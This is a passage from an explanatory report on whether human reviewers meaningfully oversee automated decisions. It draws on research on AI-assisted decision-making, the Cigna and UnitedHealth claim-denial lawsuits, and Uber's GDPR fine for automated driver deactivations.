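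De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. After excluding calls where staff had no choice, they studied 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers used the tool. Of the calls that a working version would have placed in the highest-risk group, they investigated 58% before its introduction and 71% afterwards. But they were able to resist it when it was wrong. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been well founded, because after visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

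Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. For lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. This matters to lenders because the mistake that harms a loan applicant is usually a risk score that is too high.

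The study's finding is also narrower than its title suggests. It shows that workers could limit the damage from a fault in the tool, which is valuable because most companies will eventually have such faults. It doesn't show that workers improved on the tool when it was working properly, because it compares the faulty scores with correctly calculated ones, which were themselves only predictions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, including data the tool had received incorrectly. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The score also came without an explanation, which may have made them more inclined to check the original records. The researchers couldn't test these factors separately.

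The second one is worrying if it is right. A lender that introduces a model today probably has officers who know how to assess a file without it. In ten years it may have few of them, unless it keeps training people to decide some cases unaided.

### Dividing the work

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which helped determine how many radiologists read it. One radiologist generally read mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which was the usual practice.

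Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut reading work by 44%.

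This is strong evidence that a well-designed combination can beat the previous human process, in real use and with far more people than any laboratory study. But the study had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell from it how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a smaller study in sleep medicine, did compare AI-assisted experts with the AI alone. The experts usually did no better than the AI at marking individual sleep disturbances. When the AI served as a quality check and showed how it had reached its output, they often did better at the overall counts that doctors use.

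A lender could send officers only the applications on which its model is least certain. Suppose the least certain 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions contain half of the 500 errors. The officer from the first example would correct 75 of these 250 errors and wrongly change 15 of the 750 correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 500 to 440, and the officer would review only a tenth of the applications.

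That depends on the model being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of medical records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%, because the second had a better signal for picking out likely errors. The calculation relies on an assumed model of how human reviewers perform, so these percentages are better evidence about the AI systems than about people. A lender comparing two scoring models could still ask the suppliers how much human review each would need to reach a given reliability.

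### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues help explain why the results differ so much. In Faas and colleagues' wording, an overseer needs *causal power* over the outcome, *epistemic access* to the system and the case, *self-control* and *fitting intentions*.

The JRC's participants had complete causal power because they always made the final choice. They had poor epistemic access because they had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked, and they received no feedback. The hotline workers had much better epistemic access because they had the original call and records, but somewhat less causal power because they needed approval to drop a flagged case. The experiment on AI-suggested labels suggests that people's intention to do the job properly can weaken when it takes extra work.

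These conditions are more useful for identifying a bad arrangement than for confirming a good one. A lender can fairly easily establish that an officer is allowed to overturn a refusal. It is much harder to tell from a job description whether the officer knows enough to recognise a wrong refusal, and the results for radiologists show that long professional experience doesn't guarantee this. The conditions also differ from regulators' legal tests of meaningful involvement, since an officer might satisfy a legal test and still worsen more decisions than they improve.

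### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, uses this kind of evidence to make two main objections to such policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Second, by assuming that they can, these policies promote a "false sense of security", which makes agencies more willing to adopt flawed systems and lets policymakers and suppliers escape some of the responsibility for harm.

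Green proposed institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the proposal democratically and approve or reject it. This reverses the burden of proof, because an agency could no longer justify a doubtful system by promising that somebody would check it.

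Companies have no voters to consult, so the proposal doesn't transfer directly to a private lender. A regulator, an independent certifier or the lender's board could examine the evidence instead, although the board has an obvious interest in the answer. Green's second objection applies quite easily to companies. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with "greenwashing", for the habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look good without showing what the human achieves.

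One reply is that review also serves the other purposes described earlier, by giving the applicant a hearing and making someone answerable for the decision. Faas and colleagues value oversight partly because it ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. *Better together*, an article on fairness and human oversight under the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An applicant who is refused a loan may reasonably want a person to listen to her and answer her, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the model.

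Human review after a complaint also differs from the typical experiment, in which someone reads the AI's advice and decides without new facts from an applicant. Errors can also be more common among contested decisions. If a quarter of contested refusals are wrong, an officer has to be only three times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one for half of the reversals to be correct. If 5% are wrong, the officer has to be 19 times as likely.

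This reply is convincing for review at the applicant's request. It is much weaker when an officer signs off every refusal before it goes out, because nobody hears from the applicant and the officer may be little more than a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A lender that relies on routine sign-off to make its decisions more accurate should have evidence that sign-off does so. Green asked for something similar from governments.

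### How a firm can test its reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors. The lender takes files where it knows the right answer, changes the model's output to a wrong answer, and mixes the files into an officer's ordinary work. The share of planted errors that the officer catches is an estimate of c. The lender should also include files with correct outputs, because an officer can catch every planted error by rejecting every output. It also needs to keep the test decisions from reaching real applicants.

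Small tests can mislead. If an officer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of the officer's catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily lie between about 19% and 44%. If the same officer wrongly changes 10 of 500 correct outputs, the true rate of such mistakes could lie between about 1.1% and 3.6%. With a model that errs 5% of the time and an officer who catches 30% of its errors, review helps only if the officer spoils fewer than about 1.6% of correct outputs, so even 550 test files would not show whether review helps. Pooling the results of several officers would narrow these ranges but hide differences between the officers.

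Planted errors, such as an invented income of £2 million, may also be easier to spot than a model's real errors, which often look plausible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure of this for software security, where one AI system may check code that another has written. The measure is the share of the code-writing system's real errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of planted errors it misses. If loan officers miss 40% of planted errors but 70% of the model's real ones, the ratio is 1.75, which suggests that they tend to be wrong about the same cases as the model. The lender would need to audit a sample of decisions thoroughly to find the real errors.

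A second method is to record the officer's judgement before showing the AI's output. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the output first no longer has an independent view. With this record, the lender can count how often seeing the score leads officers to correct a mistake and how often it leads them to make one. It can also compare the accuracy of officers alone, the model alone and the two together, as Vaccaro and colleagues did.

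Full assessments take longer, so the lender might require them for only a random 5% of files. These assessments would also keep officers in practice at deciding without the score. The lender may sometimes prefer to keep the officer's judgement and the score separate permanently and combine them by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements in this way was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

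Finally, the lender can compare its override rate with the model's error rate. If an audit finds that the model gets 5% of decisions wrong but officers override only 0.2%, they are correcting at most 4% of the errors. If they override 15%, at least two-thirds of the overrides must be mistakes. An override rate near 5% doesn't show that officers are catching the errors, because they may be overriding the wrong decisions. In the example at the start, officers overrode 3.4% of decisions, which looks sensible, but they made the results worse. The lender therefore has to check a sample of the overrides to see whether more than half were right.

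Asking officers how much they rely on the model is a poor way to measure their reliance. In the JRC experiment, participants' stated reliance on the AI had no significant relation to how often they followed it. Time records are more informative. Doctors at the US insurer Cigna reportedly spent a few seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a file. But reviewers who take longer may still review poorly.

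The lender should break down all these results by the applicant's gender, nationality and other protected characteristics where the law allows it to hold the data. It should also show officers their own results, such as how many of their overrides last quarter were wrong, so they can see what to improve. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the JRC study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

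## Health insurance denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

The large American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth face lawsuits alleging that software did the work of their doctors. Clinicians at both companies were formally responsible for denials, but the plaintiffs say the clinicians mostly followed the software. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and neither case had reached trial by autumn 2026.

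### How PxDx turned down claims

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors called medical directors to do this. In March 2023 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum jointly reported that Cigna had made these reviews extremely quick.

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment, and software compares each incoming claim with that list. If the procedure and diagnosis match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software flags the claim as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director, who signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

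One of the resulting denial letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been difficult to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* calls this a poor example but expresses little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer deny some claims they should pay.

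Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the savings seem to have depended on doctors not opening the files.

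### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to the internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total that is

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

or two and a half weeks' work for one person. Three medical directors handled about 264,000 denials between them over two months early that year. The busiest had 121,000, which at the average speed would take about 40 hours. If the doctors had spent even two minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

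Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said that the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim. The company also said that PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm.

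Cigna's lawyers dispute the figure of 1.2 seconds. They say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in court, that a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

Some of this defence is reasonable. PxDx does sound more like a lookup list than a model that learns from data, and a doctor may need only a moment to confirm that a policy excludes a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But by Cigna's own account, the doctor sees much the same information as the software. The doctor might notice a matching error, but would not see the patient's notes explaining why an unusual test made sense, so more time would help little without the patient's file.

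### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd decided which claims could continue. Three of the six named plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company had not used it on their claims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

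The other plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and some could also sue under California's law on unfair competition. Their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. Drozd rejected Cigna's interpretation, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

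Drozd ruled on what the plan's words mean. At that stage a judge generally has to accept the plaintiffs' account of events, so he made no finding about how long any doctor spent on a claim or what the doctor read.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed giving the two remaining named plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a wider class of patients, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

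### How nH Predict estimates a nursing stay

The UnitedHealth case concerns older people who leave hospital but still need care, often in a skilled nursing facility. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the government-funded health cover that Americans usually get at 65. These insurers can stop paying partway through a stay. The patient must then leave, pay or appeal. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, plaintiffs say they paid up to $70,000 for continued care.

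naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed the nH Predict model. It compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care they will need, including a target date for leaving. Suppose it predicts 17 days for an 85-year-old woman with a broken hip. This might be an excellent estimate of the average for people like her, and many of them would still need longer. Her own notes might show that she has an infection, or that she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. If the insurer treats day 17 as a limit, it cuts off her care because of how other people recovered.

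The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treated the estimates this way, and that employees who departed from them risked losing their jobs. The health news site STAT had reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Even if the goal applied only to the average across patients, an employee who allowed one patient an extra week would have to cut a total of a week from other patients' stays to meet it.

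UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. This could be literally true even if the allegations are also true, because a doctor may sign every denial while a target set by managers largely determines when the denials come. To settle the question, the court would need to know how often staff departed from the estimates and what happened to the staff who did.

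### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home in 2022. His insurer later stopped paying for his care. Two families filed the suit in November 2023, and more joined.

Judge John Tunheim let part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth proceed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The two surviving claims concerned the contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, and the court could compare that promise with what the company did without applying any state insurance rules. Patients in both the Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits can continue largely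 because the plan documents promised a human decision.

Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient got one overturned, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the appeals process so that no court would hear them. The company denies this.

UnitedHealth Group's account of one patient, Frank Perry, shows why appeals can feel endless. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) states that Perry received a notice ending his coverage on 10 May 2023, that the decision was overturned on 13 May, and that a new notice followed on 15 May. Perry appealed the second notice twice and lost both times, which is some evidence that the insurer was right by then.

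In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of records, including performance reviews, pay and discipline since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care, and documents from the company's internal AI Review Board. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) does not require the company to hand over the source code or data for its nH Predict model. A trial, if there is one, may therefore reveal more about how employees used the model's estimates than about how the model produced them. Elkins expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

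Her order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suspicious, but other practices may have changed too, and a higher denial rate doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

In early September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. The court had not yet certified a class, and it had not found that the software replaced doctors.

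### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate because more than 90% of claim denials are reversed on appeal. Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reported this as an alleged "90% error rate", which is a different statistic. UnitedHealth denies that it knew of any inaccuracies, and says some of the figures seem to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other insurers.

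Even a correct reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appeal. According to PBS, US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If an insurer with that appeal rate issued 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200. If 180 of those were reversed, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. The error rate across all denials would be 0.18% if the other denials were all correct, about 10.2% if 10% of them were wrong, and almost 100% if they were all wrong.

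Patients with a strong case, a determined family or a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some people with a good case are too ill or too tired to appeal. UnitedHealth notes that one of the patients in the lawsuit, Jackie Martin, did not appeal, so the reversal rate would not include that denial even if it was wrong. The 0.2% figure may also be too low for nursing care, since a bill for weeks in a facility gives people more reason to appeal than a bill for a $350 blood test.

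A reversal does not always prove that the original decision was wrong, because the patient may have sent in new records. Reversals by an outside body are better evidence of error than reversals by the insurer itself. Medicare Advantage patients whose nursing care is ending can appeal to an independent organisation. A high reversal rate at that stage would be a serious warning, but it would not show how many other patients the insurer has wrongly refused.

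### Rules for the clinician who signs

Even before 2025, California required a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any denial based on medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, added requirements for software when it took effect in January 2025. It covers AI, algorithms and other software tools used in reviews before or after treatment. Cigna argues that PxDx isn't AI and operates only after treatment, but neither argument would exempt it from the act.

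A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. In guidance the following month, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to help predict the length of a stay, but could not end care based on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient first. If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the use of nH Predict would clearly break this rule, although some of the denials in the lawsuit predate the rule.

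Several other states passed laws in 2025.

| Rules | What they require of the clinician | Checks on the software |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Decide medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The insurer must periodically review its performance and results, and regulators can inspect it |
| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | Review any denial on medical necessity, with suitable expertise; the decision must take account of the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | No specific duty to test it |
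| Texas's SB 815 | Make the denial, since software may not do so "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner can audit its use at any time |
| Maryland's HB 820 | Keep the clinician's role in the decision, which software may not replace | The insurer must review its performance at least quarterly and report whether it used AI in denials |
| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | No specific duty to test it |

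These rules would make it hard to defend a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds. But none of them sets a minimum time for reading a file, requires a log of which records the clinician opened, or limits the number of wrong denials. Insurers face deadlines, which prevent delay but don't stop them from deciding too quickly. They must also explain denials in writing, but software can write the explanation without anyone reading the file. Colorado's rules on AI decisions go further by including a test of whether the reviewer had reasonable time.

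The state laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, and ERISA does the same for health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to run the plan.

### Workload, staff targets and appeals

Before launching a system, an insurer can work out whether its doctors will have time to read the flagged files. If they won't, and the insurer can't afford more doctors, it could pay low-cost claims unchecked, as Cigna used to, or flag only the mismatches that a patient's notes could rarely explain. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. That is a fair argument for cheap checks on routine claims, but it doesn't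 justify putting a doctor's signature on a judgement the doctor didn't make.

Performance targets can stop reviewers from judging cases independently even when they have enough time to do so. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and UnitedHealth's managers allegedly measured staff by how closely they followed the model's estimates. Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right. If employees fear punishment for departing from an estimate, a low override rate mainly reflects that fear, and the company loses one of its few signs that the model is failing.

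Appeals can help reveal wrongful denials, but a lack of appeals is little evidence that the denials were correct. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reexamined. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, described the insurer's incentive: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

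Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House of Representatives committee, also raised appeals in a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica reported. She cited a figure of about 80% for denials of advance approval that were overturned on appeal. She worried that if the figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, patients whose claims went through PxDx might be paying for care their contracts covered.

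An insurer can estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample. If they review 400 and find that 40 were wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials is probably between about 7% and 13%. At ten minutes per file, the review would take about 67 hours, two-thirds of the time that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

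## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 after finding that the company had let software block some of its European drivers with no human involved. At Cigna and UnitedHealth, by contrast, a clinician was at least formally responsible for each denial. In an earlier, separate case that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought in Amsterdam, Uber said that two employees had agreed to each dismissal. The deciding question was whether those employees had done enough for their review to count as human involvement.

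### From a flag to a blocked account

Uber's drivers find their passengers through its app, so they lose that income as soon as the company deactivates their accounts. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud in how people drove. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software suspended some drivers after it flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It also acted on passenger ratings.

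According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or a low rating, and permanently for persistently low ratings. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

A long route can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked to stop at a cash machine. Even fairly accurate software will flag many honest drivers if few drivers cheat. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers cheat, and its software flags 90 of them along with 2% of the 9,900 honest drivers. Of the 288 drivers flagged, 198, or 69%, are honest.

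Human involvement is much more promising here than with the lender's accurate model, where most of the decisions an officer could overturn were correct. Even a reviewer who cleared half of the flagged drivers at random would release 99 honest drivers and 45 cheats, correcting more mistakes than they made. Uber's real figures may be quite different, but the example shows why a platform should know how often its flags are wrong before it uses them to block anyone.

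### Two employees in Kraków

The court case began with four drivers whom Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. In 2021 the court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. EU Law Analysis (2021) points out that the court accepted Uber's explanation because the drivers had not contested it.

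The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about three of the four. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the judges that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of the operational risk team then took the final step. Uber said its protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

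Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions in the three cases, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It also did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court found that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for workers' rights over their data and supported the drivers' case, adds that the reviewers worked remotely from an office in Kraków.

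Uber's written procedure was stricter than many lenders'. It required two people to consider the wider facts and reach a unanimous decision. But a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on the same software output, and a protocol shows only what employees were supposed to do. Uber would have had a stronger case with records of what each reviewer opened, what they concluded and how often the team rejected a flag.

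The court treated the fourth driver differently because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible enough that a human had really taken part in the decision. An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement and gives the driver a hearing, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer could have changed the outcome. A company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the ruling and add a short, scripted call to every dismissal.

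### Explaining fares, flags and dismissals

The Court of Appeal issued two linked rulings on the same day, about data requests made by six Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. It found that several routine processes on the two platforms were automated decisions under the GDPR. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

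The court included prices, even though a single fare rarely has a large effect on anyone. It reasoned that Uber applies its pricing system to every passenger, so the decisions together determine what a driver can earn. Nobody could sensibly check each fare before the passenger gets into the car, so people have to take responsibility for the pricing system as a whole, for example by comparing what different groups of drivers earn per hour and changing the system if the gaps look unfair.

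Drivers were entitled to an explanation of these decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, says that the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets.

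A sensible compromise is to tell a driver that Uber suspected a detour on a particular Tuesday, without revealing exactly how many extra kilometres trigger a flag. The driver needs to know about the suspected detour so that he can mention the roadworks. He doesn't need the threshold, which would be the most useful fact for someone who wanted to cheat.

However, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get one. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can crucially influence a human's final decision. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The court's narrow reading gives companies another reason to add a nominal human reviewer, since this might exempt them from explaining decisions as well as from the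 restrictions on automated ones.

Uber did not fully comply with the ruling on dismissals. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had given two of the drivers more details about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but no meaningful information about the profiling or the logic behind it. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union. That amounts to 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

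### The complaint by 171 French drivers

The fine resulted from a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, made to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The CNIL says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that it received the complaint in 2020 and further material in 2021. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data dates the complaint to 2019 and names Brahim Ben Ali as the drivers' leader.

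Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with the CNIL. The same complaint had already resulted in two fines: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the CNIL, Uber's decisions counted as solely automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to assess how carefully anyone had read a file, the question that made the court case difficult.

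The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The law caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which would make the fine a little under half the maximum of roughly €1.78 billion.

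### Uber's defence and appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. It denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It also said that only a small number of drivers were affected, and that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings.

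The figure of 126 drivers covers only one of several years and excludes everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, overstates the fine per person affected. The authority has not published its own count. It based the fine on Uber's turnover, as European regulators normally do, partly because a fine based only on the harm to a few drivers might not deter such a large company. Uber's objection has some merit, though, because the number of people affected is relevant to how serious an infringement is.

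Uber said its staff had reviewed the permanent deactivations for fraud, but the Court of Appeal found that review little more than symbolic for three of the four drivers. A short suspension can also be costly. A driver who normally clears €150 a day loses €450 in three days and may still owe the week's car payment.

ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber's statement that the authority had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber added that it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. By 8 October, Uber had appealed the fine, and no court had given a final judgment.

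The six-year delay between the complaint and the fine is a serious weakness in this kind of enforcement. A driver whom Uber wrongly blocked in 2019 would have found other work or given up the car long before the fine. The fine doesn't compensate anyone either, although the Swiss group PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action that would seek money for drivers.

### The three conditions of Article 22

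Article 22 of the GDPR restricts a decision only if it meets three conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets them out:

- There must be a decision about a person. Uber's deactivations clearly qualify. A fraud score that nobody uses would probably not.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This is where Uber's two employees mattered.
- It must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Ending a contract is a legal effect, and losing access to work for a time can be similarly significant.

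Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities largely prevent companies from avoiding the second condition by adding a token human reviewer. The authorities adopted the guidelines in 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the new European Data Protection Board endorsed them that May. They require meaningful human involvement, which means the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

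The guidelines also tell companies to record how far humans take part and at what stage, as part of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. With a good record, Uber might have avoided some of its difficulties in court. Rubber-stamping is forbidden, but the guidelines don't say how many minutes a reviewer needs or how often one should disagree with the software, so a company may not know exactly when its own process becomes rubber-stamping.

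They also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company breaks it even if the person affected never objects. The Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. This matters to drivers because they may not know that software made the decision. If Article 22 only gave them a right to object, Uber could have continued until each driver found out and complained.

### Exceptions and safeguards

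Article 22's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent all have limits. Under the guidelines, the contract exception applies only where automation is necessary, so a company can't rely on it if it could achieve the same aim effectively by less intrusive means. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a driver who refuses would lose the work.

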